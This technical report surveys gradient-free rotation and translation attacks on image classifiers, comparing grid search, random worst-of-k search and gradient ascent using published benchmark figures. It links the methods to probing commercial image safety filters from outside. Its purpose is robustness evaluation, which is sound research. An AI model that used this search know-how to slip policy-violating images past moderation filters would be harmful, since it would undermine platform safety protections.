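# Gradient-free spatial attacks on image classifiers and image safety filters

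## Background: image classifiers, attacks and how the size of a change is measured

A spatial attack moves the pixels of an image, for example by a small rotation or shift, to make an image classifier give the wrong answer. A gradient-free search looks for such a change by trying candidates and observing the model's outputs, without calculating gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input. Most research on fooling classifiers has studied faint noise added across the pixels, for which the strongest methods use gradients. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) found in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* that these methods do poorly for rotations and shifts, while trial and error does well. This matters in practice because online platforms screen uploaded pictures with classifiers, and someone trying to get past them usually has to rely on trial and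 error.

### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers. A photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard research set of small colour images in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers in total. Researchers usually scale these numbers to between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright). An image classifier is a function that takes this list and returns one score per class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. The function contains adjustable numbers called weights, often millions of them.

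Training sets the weights by reducing a loss, a number that measures how bad the scores are on an image whose correct label is known. The loss is near zero when almost all the confidence goes to the correct label and large when it goes elsewhere. A training program repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to lower the average loss. It finds the direction of each change by computing a gradient, which lists how fast the loss would change if each weight increased slightly.

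An attacker can also use gradients, but holds the weights fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. This gradient gives the direction in which to change the image so that the loss rises fastest. A first-order attack steps repeatedly in that direction.

The attacker wants to produce an adversarial example. Engstrom and colleagues define this as an altered image $x'$ that looks similar to the original image $x$ but gets a different label from the classifier $C$, so that $C(x') \neq C(x)$. Anyone can check the labels by running the classifier, but there is no agreed formula for similarity, since writing one would mean formalising human perception.

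Attacks on classifiers predate modern image classifiers. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces early cases to work on spam filters in 2004. It dates the gradient-based method to 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues and Biggio and colleagues found it independently. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy wrote in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that the human eye could not tell some of the first altered photographs from the originals.

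### Norms and the norm-based threat model

In place of "looks similar", researchers mostly put a distance. Write $\delta = x' - x$ for the list of changes to the pixel values. A norm boils that list down to one number, its size:

- $\ell_1$ is the sum of the absolute changes.
- $\ell_2$ is the ordinary straight-line distance: square the changes, add them, take the root.
- $\ell_\infty$ is the largest single change, whatever happens elsewhere.

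For a change of $(0.1,\ 0,\ -0.2,\ 0)$ to four pixels, the $\ell_1$ size is 0.3, the $\ell_2$ size is about 0.22 and the $\ell_\infty$ size is 0.2. All three belong to the family $\|\delta\|_p = \left(\sum_k |\delta_k|^p\right)^{1/p}$, with $\ell_\infty$ as the limit when $p$ goes to infinity. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) remark in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* that the field defaults to these three norms without further investigation.

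A threat model states which changes an attacker may make and what access they have to the model. A norm-based threat model allows every change $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$, for some small limit $\varepsilon$. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard based on such threat models and set the limits that most people now use: $\ell_\infty$ of 8/255 or $\ell_2$ of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, and $\ell_\infty$ of 4/255 on ImageNet, a much larger set of full-size photographs. Image files store brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets every colour value move by up to eight steps, about 3% of the range.

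The leaderboard ranks models by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model labels correctly under every allowed change. Nobody can compute this exactly for a network of useful size, so evaluators run attacks and count the images that the model still labels correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weak attack can make a model look much more robust than it is. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still uses the same limits on the size of a change as the standard. It reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model on the $\ell_\infty$ board labels 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.28% under attack. The CIFAR-10 models in that comparison all date from 2024 or earlier.

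The workhorse attack under a norm limit is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) set out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. For $\ell_\infty$ it goes like this:

1. Start from a random point within the allowed distance of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every pixel value by a small fixed amount $\alpha$, up or down according to the sign of its slope.
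4. If the result has left the allowed region, bring it back to the nearest allowed point.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the loss stops rising.

In symbols, $x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$, where $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ the weights, $y$ the right label and $\Pi$ the bringing-back of step 4. (The loss goes up, so "descent" is a misnomer that survives because the method descends on the loss with its sign flipped.)

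An attack that follows the gradient can stop at a local maximum of the loss and miss a higher one. Mądry and colleagues checked for this by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of five images per dataset. The runs ended at many different points, but the losses there were nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they granted that isolated higher maxima might exist. Their defence, adversarial training, therefore trains the model on the most damaging images the attack can find. Confidence in first-order attacks rests largely on this finding, which concerns only pixel noise.

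### The rotation-translation attack

A threat model does not have to use a norm. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) defines the adversarial error rate for any set of allowed changes, such as a norm ball or a range of rotations and shifts.

A rotation-translation attack has three parameters: an angle $\theta$ (no longer the weights), a horizontal shift $\delta u$ and a vertical shift $\delta v$. With the centre of the image as the origin, Engstrom and colleagues move the pixel at $(u, v)$ to a new position $(u', v')$, where

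$$u' = u\cos\theta - v\sin\theta + \delta u, \qquad v' = u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta + \delta v.$$

The sine and cosine terms rotate the picture about its centre, and the last term in each equation shifts it. For example, a pixel ten places to the right of the centre, rotated by 30° and shifted three pixels horizontally, lands at $u' = 10\cos 30° + 3 \approx 11.66$ and $v' = 10 \sin 30° = 5$. Engstrom and colleagues limit the rotation to 30° and the shift to roughly 10% of the image size in each direction, or three pixels on CIFAR-10. These limits play the role that $\varepsilon$ plays for noise.

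There is no pixel at position 11.66, so software works backwards from the new image. For each new pixel, it computes the point in the old image that the pixel came from, then blends the four old pixels around that point, a method called bilinear interpolation. Each old pixel's weight is $(1 - |\Delta u|)(1 - |\Delta v|)$, where $\Delta u$ and $\Delta v$ are its horizontal and vertical distances from the point. For example, if the point lies exactly on a row, 0.66 of the way from one pixel to the next, the new pixel takes 34% of its value from the first and 66% from the second. Because of this blending, rotation also blurs the picture slightly.

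Some pixels in the transformed image correspond to points outside the original. Engstrom and colleagues fill these with black, which leaves dark wedges at the corners of a rotated image. They also show examples with reflection padding, which fills the gaps by mirroring the image at its edges. The choice matters because the black wedges, rather than the rotation, might change the classifier's output.

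### A shift of one pixel

Suppose one row of a greyscale picture, 32 pixels wide, alternates between white (1) and black (0), so its values are 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Shifting the row one pixel to the right and filling the gap at the left with black gives 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. Every pixel has changed by 1, the most a pixel can change.

A person sees the same stripes in both rows, but the $\ell_\infty$ size of that shift is 1, or 255/255, nearly 32 times the usual limit of 8/255. Its $\ell_2$ size is $\sqrt{32} \approx 5.7$, more than eleven times the RobustBench limit for a whole colour image.

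Stripes are the extreme case, while shifting a picture of a blank wall would barely change its pixels. But $\ell_\infty$ measures only the largest change to any pixel value, so a one-pixel shift reaches the maximum size if the image has a single hard edge between black and white lying across the direction of motion. Robust accuracy measured at 8/255 therefore excludes almost all whole-pixel shifts of real photographs.

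*Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slight rotation is nearly invisible yet large in norm, and that a change that is small in norm, such as deleting a few important edges, can alter what a person sees. The second problem is less serious at the standard limits, which Croce and colleagues adopted because the true label should survive any change within them. They still call robustness to small norm-bounded changes necessary but not sufficient.

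Sen and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms in their attacks. Half of the 27 did so because other papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that norms match human perception well. Sen and colleagues then tested how people perceive small image changes and, based on the results, cautioned against using pixel norms to define "small". They gave the same warning about structural similarity, a popular image-quality score, and about distances taken from inside a neural network. It is therefore well established that pixel norms differ from human judgements of similarity, but there is no established better measure. The rotation-translation attack avoids the problem for one narrow family of changes by capping the angle and the shift.

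### Levels of access

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, sort attacks by the information they require. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can use them to compute gradients. An attacker who sees only the confidence scores can still estimate gradients by changing the input slightly and measuring how the scores change. This method doesn't work when the attacker sees only the final decision. In a fourth type of attack, the attacker trains a substitute model on similar data, attacks the substitute, and hopes the result carries over to the target.

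*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) groups score-based and decision-based attacks together as gradient-free. These attacks can work well even with pixel noise. The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues uses only the model's decisions. It starts from an image the model already gets wrong and moves towards the original, keeping each step only if the model stays wrong. On three ImageNet networks, it ended about as close to the original as the best gradient-based attacks did. Decision-based attacks like this have to query the model repeatedly, though NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than a thousand queries.

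Rotations and shifts are much easier to search because there are only three numbers to choose, the angle and the horizontal and vertical shifts. Grid search tries every combination from a fixed list of angles and shifts. Worst-of-k tries $k$ random combinations and keeps the one on which the model does worst. Both need only the model's outputs, and the predicted label is enough if any wrong label will do. The same brute force is infeasible for pixel noise, where even two candidate values for each of 3,072 numbers would give $2^{3072}$ combinations.

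Gradient-free methods are also useful for checking the results of gradient-based attacks. In what is called gradient masking, a model has uninformative gradients, for instance because it contains a non-differentiable step, but is still easy to fool. Gradient-based attacks fail against such a model, so it appears robust.

### Image safety filters

An image safety filter is a classifier that decides whether an image breaks a content policy. *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026) describes three commercial examples. Each service takes an image and returns categories, such as sexual or violent content, with a confidence score or a coarse grade of likelihood. One also returns an overall verdict, while the other two let the customer decide what counts as unsafe. None provides access to its weights or gradients, so anyone probing a filter from outside must use gradient-free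 search or a substitute model.

For a filter, the attack success rate is the share of initially flagged images that pass after a change. Alecci and colleagues use the filter's classification of the unaltered image as the baseline, so their rate measures how stable the classifications are. A filter could have a low rate even if it misclassified many of the original images.

Platforms also match uploads against lists of known images. A matching system computes a compact fingerprint of each upload and looks for the same or a similar fingerprint on its list. It can recognise copies of listed images but cannot classify new ones. This report does not cover matching systems. They work differently from classifiers and have different weaknesses, so evidence about classifiers should not be taken as evidence about them.

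### Origins of spatial attacks

Fawzi and Frossard (2015) set out in *Manitest* to measure how far a picture must move before a classifier changes its answer. Engstrom and colleagues credit them with first observing that small rotations and translations fool neural networks on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

The $\ell_2$ distance between an image and its transformed version doesn't reliably rank transformations by size. It stops growing once a shifted object no longer overlaps its old position, so a slight shift and a large shift with a rotation can get the same distance. The earliest work on the subject instead added up the small $\ell_2$ changes along the shortest continuous path of transformed images from the original to the new one. Its algorithm lays a grid over the possible transformations, works outward from the original image in order of path length, and stops at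 the first transformation that changes the label. The algorithm uses only the classifier's decision, so it needs no gradients, although it was designed for measurement rather than attack.

On MNIST, two classifiers with almost equal test error, 0.7% and 0.8%, scored 1.7 and 2.1 for resistance to shifts, so similar accuracy on ordinary test images did not mean similar resistance. On CIFAR-10, resistance rose with the number of layers in the network, but for images of average resistance or below, the altered image that fooled the three-layer network was hardly distinguishable from the original. That network had a 22.7% error rate on unaltered images, which is high by current standards.

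Later work used gradients. *Geometric robustness of deep networks* (2017) introduced ManiFool, which follows the gradient step by step while keeping the result a transformed version of the original picture. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) dropped the restriction to rotations and shifts. Its attack gives every pixel its own small displacement and uses gradients to minimise the sum of two terms. One rewards the wrong label, and the other keeps the warp smooth by penalising neighbouring pixels for moving differently.

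Ninety-three online workers saw an original image and its warped version side by side for two seconds. They picked the warped one as more realistic in 47% of trials, close to the 50% expected if they could not tell the two apart. The warping attack fooled two ordinary CIFAR-10 networks about 99% of the time. Against networks adversarially trained on pixel noise, it succeeded in 28% to 50% of cases, while two noise attacks succeeded in at most 23%. The comparison with the noise attacks is loose because they had a hard size limit, while the warp had only a smoothness penalty. Xiao and colleagues could not impose a common limit because, as the striped row illustrates, a shift of one pixel would have exceeded it.

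## Controlled experiments: gradient ascent against search over rotations and translations

Attacks are easiest to compare when they all search the same set of changes. Engstrom and colleagues ran three attacks on one fixed set of rotations and shifts. One attack follows gradients, while the other two only try transformations and check the outputs. The work first appeared in 2017 and was formally published in 2019, so its classifiers and accuracy figures are dated. The ranking of the attacks is the lasting result, and later groups have tested it in several ways.

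### Three attacks on one set of transformations

All three attacks keep to the limits of 30° and about 10% of the picture's size. The shift limit is three pixels on MNIST, as on CIFAR-10, and 24 pixels on ImageNet, where the pictures are 299 pixels wide. Within those limits, each attack looks for the angle and shifts that give the highest loss:

$$\max_{\delta u,\ \delta v,\ \theta}\ L\big(T(x;\ \delta u, \delta v, \theta),\ y\big).$$

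Here $T$ stands for the transformed picture and $y$ for its correct label.

The first-order attack starts from a random angle and shift. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to those three numbers instead of the pixels. This works because blending makes every pixel of the new picture change gradually as the picture turns or slides. For the angle, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \sum_k \frac{\partial L}{\partial x'_k}\,\frac{\partial x'_k}{\partial \theta}.$$

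The first factor is how fast the loss changes with pixel $k$ of the transformed picture, and the second is how fast that pixel changes as the picture rotates. The derivative with respect to each shift has the same form.

The attack takes 200 steps, each 1% of the parameter's range. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) adopted the same step sizes, 0.03 pixels and 0.3°, in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*. Two hundred such steps add up to six pixels and 60°, the full width of the allowed range, so the attack has enough steps to reach any allowed transformation if the gradients point the right way.

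The grid search combines five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles, all equally spaced, for a total of 775 transformations. On CIFAR-10, the shifts are −3, −1.5, 0, 1.5 and 3 pixels, and the angles run from −30° to 30° in steps of 2°. An image counts towards grid accuracy only if the classifier classifies it correctly under all 775 transformations. The third attack is worst-of-10.

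Engstrom and colleagues ran these attacks on a small convolutional network for MNIST and on two residual networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Residual networks are a standard design with shortcuts between layers. The table gives the accuracy of the ordinary versions of these models.

| Attack | Effort per image | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.31% | 92.62% | 75.96% |
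| One random transformation | 1 query | 94.23% | 60.93% | 63.39% |
| First-order | 200 gradient steps | 79.84% | 62.69% | 63.12% |
| Worst-of-10 | 10 queries | 73.32% | 20.13% | 47.83% |
| Grid search | 775 queries | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |

Picking the worst of ten random rotations and translations (worst-of-10) reduced accuracy more than 200 steps of the first-order attack on every dataset. The first-order attack's accuracy reduction was 27% as large as grid search's on MNIST, 33% on CIFAR-10 and 29% on ImageNet. For worst-of-10, the figures were 35%, 81% and 63%.

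On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, accuracy under the first-order attack was within two points of accuracy under a single random transformation. Since the attack starts from a random transformation, that starting point could account for nearly all the damage, and the 200 gradient steps may have added almost nothing. The steps clearly helped only on MNIST, where they lowered accuracy from about 94% to 80%.

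The three attacks ranked in the same order on all 13 models, some of which had been trained on rotated images or pixel noise. The starkest example is an ImageNet model trained with random rotations and shifts. Its accuracy was 65.96% on unaltered images and 66.05% under the first-order attack, so testing with gradients alone would have made it look immune. Grid search reduced its accuracy to 32.90%.

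Combining rotations with shifts also lowers accuracy more than using either alone. On MNIST, accuracy was 89.80% under a grid of shifts, 70.98% under a grid of rotations, and 26.02% under the combined grid. An attacker who tuned the angle and the shifts separately would therefore miss many of the failures.

Rotations and translations still fool classifiers when no part of the object is cropped out. Engstrom and colleagues placed the pictures on a larger black canvas, so that nothing left the frame, and trained new models on the padded pictures. Grid search still cut accuracy to 6.55% on CIFAR-10 and 15.38% on ImageNet, so missing content is not the main cause of the errors. The filling at the edges does have some effect, since models trained with black filling did markedly worse when tested with mirrored edges, and vice versa.

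### Why gradient ascent stalls

Gradient ascent has trouble partly because the gradient only describes shifts of a fraction of a pixel. Suppose the picture moves sideways by a fraction $s$ of a pixel. With bilinear interpolation, a new pixel takes the value $(1-s)\,a + s\,b$, where $a$ and $b$ are two neighbouring pixels of the old picture. The derivative with respect to $s$ is $b - a$, which involves no other pixel in the row. A shift of three pixels would bring different pixels into that position, and the gradient contains no information about them.

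Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss for a few randomly chosen images while varying the angle and the horizontal shift, and found many separate peaks. Most of the peaks are low enough that the classifier still gives the right answer. Gradient ascent can miss the worst transformation because it climbs the peak nearest its starting point and stops, even if a much higher peak lies a few degrees away.

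On MNIST, the loss has fewer peaks but large flat regions, where it hardly changes with the angle or the shift. The gradient there is close to zero and gives no useful direction. Digits are white strokes on a black background, and a confident classifier's loss can stay near zero over a wide range of positions before the classifier suddenly fails.

The angles that fool a model are scattered too. For 50 random ImageNet pictures, Engstrom and colleagues recorded whether the model classified the picture correctly at each angle in the rotation grid. The angles that caused errors did not form one continuous band. A model might misclassify a picture at 8°, classify it correctly at 12° and misclassify it again at 20°. Testing a classifier only at the largest allowed angle, or at a few round values, can therefore miss failures at other angles.

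Gradient ascent works for pixel noise even though the loss surface is complicated there too. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from different points and found that almost all the local maxima had similar loss, so it matters little which one the attack reaches. For rotations and translations, the loss varies so much between local maxima that the outcome depends on the starting point.

The number of parameters probably explains some of this difference. A point is a local peak only if the loss falls in every direction. As a simplified model, suppose that at each level point the loss surface has an even chance of curving down along each axis, independently of the others. With three parameters, one level point in eight would be a peak. With the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 picture, the share would be one in $2^{3072}$, so there would nearly always be some way to keep climbing. This shows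 how gradient ascent can succeed on pixels but get stuck on rotations and translations. Real loss surfaces don't have this independence, however, and Engstrom and colleagues offer the low dimension only as an apparent reason.

### The arithmetic of random tries

Random search doesn't depend on the shape of the surface at all. Let $p$ be the share of allowed transformations that fool the model on a given image. One random try misses with probability $1-p$, and $k$ independent tries all miss with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

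$$P = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

If a fifth of the transformations fool the model, ten random tries succeed with probability $1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%$. If only one in a hundred does, ten tries succeed about 10% of the time. To reach 95%, the attacker needs 14 tries in the first case and 299 in the second. For a given number of tries, the probability of success depends only on the fraction of transformations that fool the model, not on the number of parameters or how scattered those transformations are.

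The share $p$ varies widely from image to image. Engstrom and colleagues counted the grid points at which each image fails. Most images failed at only a few, but a significant fraction failed at 20% or more. On MNIST, about one in ten of the digits that the model originally classified correctly failed at 20% or more of the grid points.

The variation in $p$ between images explains why worst-of-10 is a strong attack but falls well short of the grid. On CIFAR-10, one random transformation left about 66% of the correctly classified images correct, so the average $p$ is roughly 34%. If every image had that same $p$, ten tries would leave $0.66^{10}$, or about 1.5%, of them correct. The measured accuracy after ten tries was 20.13%, because the first few tries fool the classifier on the images with a large $p$, and ten tries are too few for the rest. On ImageNet, the same calculation predicts an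 accuracy of about 12% after ten tries, but the measured accuracy was 47.83%. Even the full grid left accuracy at 31.42%, so for many ImageNet images, no transformation on the grid fooled the classifier.

For pure rotation, $p$ can be computed exactly. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) uses a version of rotation that rounds each pixel to the nearest position instead of blending. Many slightly different angles then produce the same picture, so the number of distinct rotated pictures is finite. For a picture 224 pixels square and rotations of up to 2° either way, there are at most 95,496 of them, and a computer can check every one.

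They did this for ten pictures on each of six ImageNet classifiers. On average, the answer changed for 9,758 of the rotated pictures (about 10% of the maximum) with ResNet-50, a network design that Engstrom and colleagues also used, and for 25,308 (about 27%) with the older VGG-19. For a picture with a share of 10%, at least one of ten random rotations of no more than 2° would change the answer about 65% of the time. Ten pictures is a small sample. The shares may be lower for ordinary rotation, because blending would smooth away the jagged edges that rounding leaves.

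### Could a better gradient attack keep up?

Engstrom and colleagues report one random start per image and no gradient smoothing, so a stronger first-order attack might narrow the gap with search.

The obvious way to improve gradient ascent is to restart it from many random points. Ten restarts would do at least as well as worst-of-10 if the attack also checked its starting points, because those are ten random transformations. But much of its success would then come from the random starts. Four runs of 200 steps would also take more queries than the 775 in the full grid, even before counting the extra work of computing gradients. With only three parameters to search, a gradient attack is worth using only if it finds the worst case within three or four runs.

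Longer steps would carry the attack past the low peaks. But if a step covers several degrees, the slope at its start does little to predict the loss at its end, and the attack begins to resemble a random walk. Averaging the gradient over many nearby angles and shifts would smooth out small bumps in the loss surface. It would also blur the narrow regions where the classifier fails, and each average requires one gradient computation per point. These arguments are based on the shape of the surface, and an experiment could still prove them wrong.

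Yang and colleagues provide a second direct comparison of the gradient attack and grid search, using networks trained against the gradient attack. They tested on CIFAR-10, its 100-class counterpart CIFAR-100, and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset | No attack | Gradient attack | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 96.06% | 95.46% | 87.29% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.83% | 89.87% | 69.74% |
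| CIFAR-100 | 68.87% | 65.56% | 37.87% |

On CIFAR-10, the gradient attack lowered the network's accuracy by two points, and the grid search lowered it by 22. This comparison puts the gradient attack at a disadvantage, since these networks were trained against it. Still, the failures clearly remained after training, which had only removed the gradient attack's ability to find them. Yang and colleagues also found that the same gradient steps work well for choosing training images, so the gradients must carry some information. The steps may be good enough for training because it only requires harder images, not the worst-case image that an evaluation has to find.

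Pei and colleagues report a far larger gap, with exhaustive search finding up to 64.8 times as many failures as a gradient method. This is weak evidence about rotations, because the figure concerns changes in brightness and counts every brightness value that changes the model's answer. An attacker needs only one such value per picture, so the ratio can be huge even where both methods fool the same pictures.

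The strongest case for using gradients comes from *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, whose ManiFool attack is more elaborate than plain gradient ascent. The attack runs separately for each of the most likely wrong classes, reducing the gap between the scores of the current class and that wrong class. At each step, it finds the small transformation that best follows the gradient, searches for the step length that closes the gap fastest, and adds some of the previous step as momentum. Each run stops when the label changes, and the attack keeps the smallest successful transformation across all runs. The step-length search and momentum were partly meant to keep the attack from getting stuck, and in practice they helped.

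The paper compares ManiFool with the grid-based method of Fawzi and Frossard on 1,000 MNIST digits. Both methods search for the smallest transformation that changes the label, so a lower average distance means a better attack.

| Allowed changes | ManiFool distance | Grid distance | ManiFool time | Grid time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.6 s | 2.7 s |
| Rotation and shifts | 1.40 | 1.33 | 3.6 s | 23.9 s |
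| Scaling and shifts | 1.41 | 1.32 | 6.2 s | 34.6 s |
| All three | 1.26 | 1.25 | 3.1 s | 29.5 s |

For rotations and shifts, ManiFool found fooling transformations about 5% larger than the grid search's, in less than a sixth of the time. The size gap was widest with two parameters (9%) and narrowest with four (1%). This fits the idea that extra directions make it easier to escape low peaks, but a grid over four parameters may also be too coarse to find the smallest fooling transformation.

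So a careful first-order attack can come close to the worst case, at least on average and on MNIST. This may not carry over fully, because MNIST is the dataset with the fewest peaks. ManiFool also has an easier task, since it can keep transforming the picture until the label changes, whereas Engstrom and colleagues test whether the model fails within fixed limits. An attack that misses a failure at 20° and finds one at 35° scores slightly worse on ManiFool's measure but fails on theirs if the limit is between the two. On ImageNet, the ManiFool paper used only ManiFool because the grid method was too slow, so there is no true worst case to compare it with. Engstrom and colleagues therefore say it is unclear how close ManiFool comes to the worst case.

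### Searches that use earlier results

Grid search and worst-of-k both choose each query without using the results of earlier ones. A search that used those results should need fewer queries, but this depends on how it used them.

Barbany Mayor (2020), in *Affine-Invariant Robust Training*, tried an evolution strategy, a method that improves a single candidate through random mutation. For rotations and shifts, it works like this:

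1. Start from the unaltered picture.
2. Add a random offset to the current angle and shifts.
3. Keep the new transformation if the classifier does at least as badly on it as on the old one.
4. Make the offsets 1.5 times larger after a success and about 10% smaller after a failure, then go back to step 2.

On an ordinary MNIST network, ten rounds of this strategy left accuracy at 37.6%, while ten random tries left 27.2% and the 775-point grid left 0%. The network differs from the one Engstrom and colleagues used, so these figures are comparable only with each other. Running the strategy for 100 rounds left accuracy at 37.9%, so 90 extra queries per image did not lower accuracy further. Barbany Mayor suggests that the random offsets, which cluster around the current point, rarely reach the extreme angles and shifts where most failures lie. The evidence comes from a project report on one small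 network, but the result is what one would expect from the loss surface. Although the strategy uses no gradients, it explores mainly around its current position and gets stuck much as gradient ascent does.

GeoRobust, the tool introduced in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023), treats the allowed angles, shifts and scalings as a box and tests the transformation at its centre. It then cuts the box into thirds along its longest sides and tests the centres of the new boxes. It continues dividing boxes, favouring those where the classifier did badly at the centre and those that are still large and therefore mostly unexplored. Because every box is eventually divided, the search cannot get permanently stuck at a weak local optimum. GeoRobust needs the classifier's scores to measure how far the correct class is ahead of the next-highest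 class, but it doesn't need gradients.

The method also comes with a guarantee, provided there is a limit $K$ on how fast the classifier's lead can change as the transformation changes. After $T$ rounds with $n$ parameters, the gap between the worst case found and the true worst case is less than

$$K\,(T+1)^{-1/n}.$$

To halve this bound, the search needs about $2^n$ times as many rounds, which is eight times as many for three parameters and 16 times as many for four. The guarantee is therefore useful only when the attacker has just a few parameters to choose.

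Wang and colleagues tested an ImageNet network with rotations up to 20°, shifts up to 22.4 pixels and scaling up to 10%. GeoRobust and a large grid search both reduced accuracy from 74% to 46%, and random search reduced it to 49%. GeoRobust took 4.5 seconds per image. With rotation alone, all three methods reduced accuracy to 58%, so careful search beat random search only when the attack had more parameters. Bayesian optimisation, a related method, fits a statistical model to the losses seen so far and uses it to pick the next try, balancing promising regions against unexplored ones.

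These results suggest that searching the whole range matters more than whether a method uses gradients. Random search, the grid and GeoRobust do this and perform well, while plain gradient ascent and the evolution strategy search only near their current point and perform badly. ManiFool, which uses momentum and several runs per image, falls in between.

The number of queries in a grid search multiplies with every added parameter. Barbany Mayor also allowed shearing, which slants the picture, and separate scaling of its width and height, for six parameters in all. Trying five values for each of the three new parameters would turn 775 queries into 96,875. But ten random tries over the six parameters reduced an ordinary MNIST network's accuracy to 0.16%, because the larger set contained many more transformations that fooled it.

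### How close the grid comes to the worst case

Grid accuracy is itself an upper bound, since an image that passes at 10° and at 12° might still fail at 11°.

Yang and colleagues first confirmed that the grid search sharply reduces the accuracy of ordinary networks. With their own residual network, averaged over five training runs, accuracy fell from 95.48% to 18.85% on SVHN, from 92.11% to 9.52% on CIFAR-10, and from 70.23% to 5.09% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack is higher than the 2.80% that Engstrom and colleagues measured, but both results support the same conclusion.

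A finer grid of 7,500 transformations, with ten values for each shift and 75 angles, lowered accuracy by a further 0.4 to 2.5 percentage points across three networks on each of the three datasets. The largest drop was on CIFAR-10, from 68.14% to 65.69%. Testing nearly ten times as many transformations found few new failures, so the 775-point grid is a good approximation for pictures of this size.

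All nine networks in that check had trained on worst-of-10 transformations, which may have removed some of the narrow failures that a coarse grid misses. Such misses hardly matter for ordinary networks on CIFAR-10, which have less than ten points of accuracy left to lose. They matter more on ImageNet, where five values spread over 48 pixels leave 12-pixel gaps between neighbouring shifts, so the 31.42% in the original experiment may well overstate the model's worst-case accuracy. Using shifts alone, Wang and colleagues found that GeoRobust reduced their ImageNet network's accuracy to 57%, slightly below the 59% reached with the grid.

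### Newer networks

The original comparison tested only convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture. Many later classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the picture into patches and combine information across them. In 2023, Wang and colleagues tested GeoRobust on 18 ImageNet classifiers, including several transformers, and it lowered the accuracy of every one by at least 20 percentage points.

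Michaeli and Soudry (2025) ran a more recent test in *Alias-Free ViT*. They trained two sizes of a transformer called XCiT on ImageNet and tried every whole-pixel shift up to six pixels (less than 3% of the image width) in each direction, 169 in all. Pixels that left one side reappeared on the other, so none were lost. When each picture was scored on its worst shift, accuracy fell from 82.0% to 70.9% for the larger network and from 70.4% to 50.9% for the smaller. A single random shift changed the answer for about 9% of pictures with the larger network and 16% with the smaller, so here too the worst of many tries did much more damage than one.

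The experiment is recent, but the XCiT design dates from 2021, and Michaeli and Soudry tested neither rotations nor a gradient attack. Their result supports the claim that simple search still finds failures in fairly accurate networks. It doesn't show whether a gradient attack would now do better than search.

It does, however, point to a likely cause of the uneven loss surface. Many networks shrink the picture as they process it by keeping only some positions, for example every second one. Keeping every second value of the striped row 1, 0, 1, 0 gives 1, 1. If the row is first shifted by one pixel, the same operation gives 0, 0, and after a shift of two pixels it gives 1, 1 again, away from the edge. This effect, called aliasing, makes the network's internal values rise and fall as the picture slides, which could easily produce a series of peaks in the loss. Michaeli and Soudry rebuilt XCiT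 to suppress aliasing, and also changed other parts that respond to position. In the larger rebuilt network, the worst of the 169 shifts lowered accuracy by half a point, from 81.8% to 81.3%, compared with 11 points in the original.

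## Measurements across training datasets and architectures

Aliasing comes from a network's design, but the training images also affect how easily a rotation or shift fools a classifier. Engstrom and colleagues found very different failure rates on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Later researchers have tried to separate the effect of the images from that of the network's design and size. Most tested shifts, so there is less evidence on rotations.

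### Random and worst-case accuracy on three datasets

The table covers models not specially trained against rotations. "Grid" means the 775 combined rotations and shifts described above. The last two columns give accuracy when the grid contains only shifts or only rotations.

| Model | Unaltered | One random transformation | Grid | Shifts only | Rotations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.31% | 94.23% | 26.02% | 89.80% | 70.98% |
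| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.62% | 60.93% | 2.80% | 66.17% | 24.71% |
| CIFAR-10, no random crops | 90.34% | 54.64% | 1.86% | 46.07% | 18.34% |
| CIFAR-10, black canvas | 91.81% | 70.23% | 6.55% | 83.38% | 12.44% |
| ImageNet, standard | 75.96% | 63.39% | 31.42% | 60.42% | 44.98% |
| ImageNet, no random crops | 70.81% | 59.09% | 16.52% | 45.17% | 34.17% |
| ImageNet, black canvas | 73.60% | 46.59% | 15.38% | 28.03% | 23.81% |

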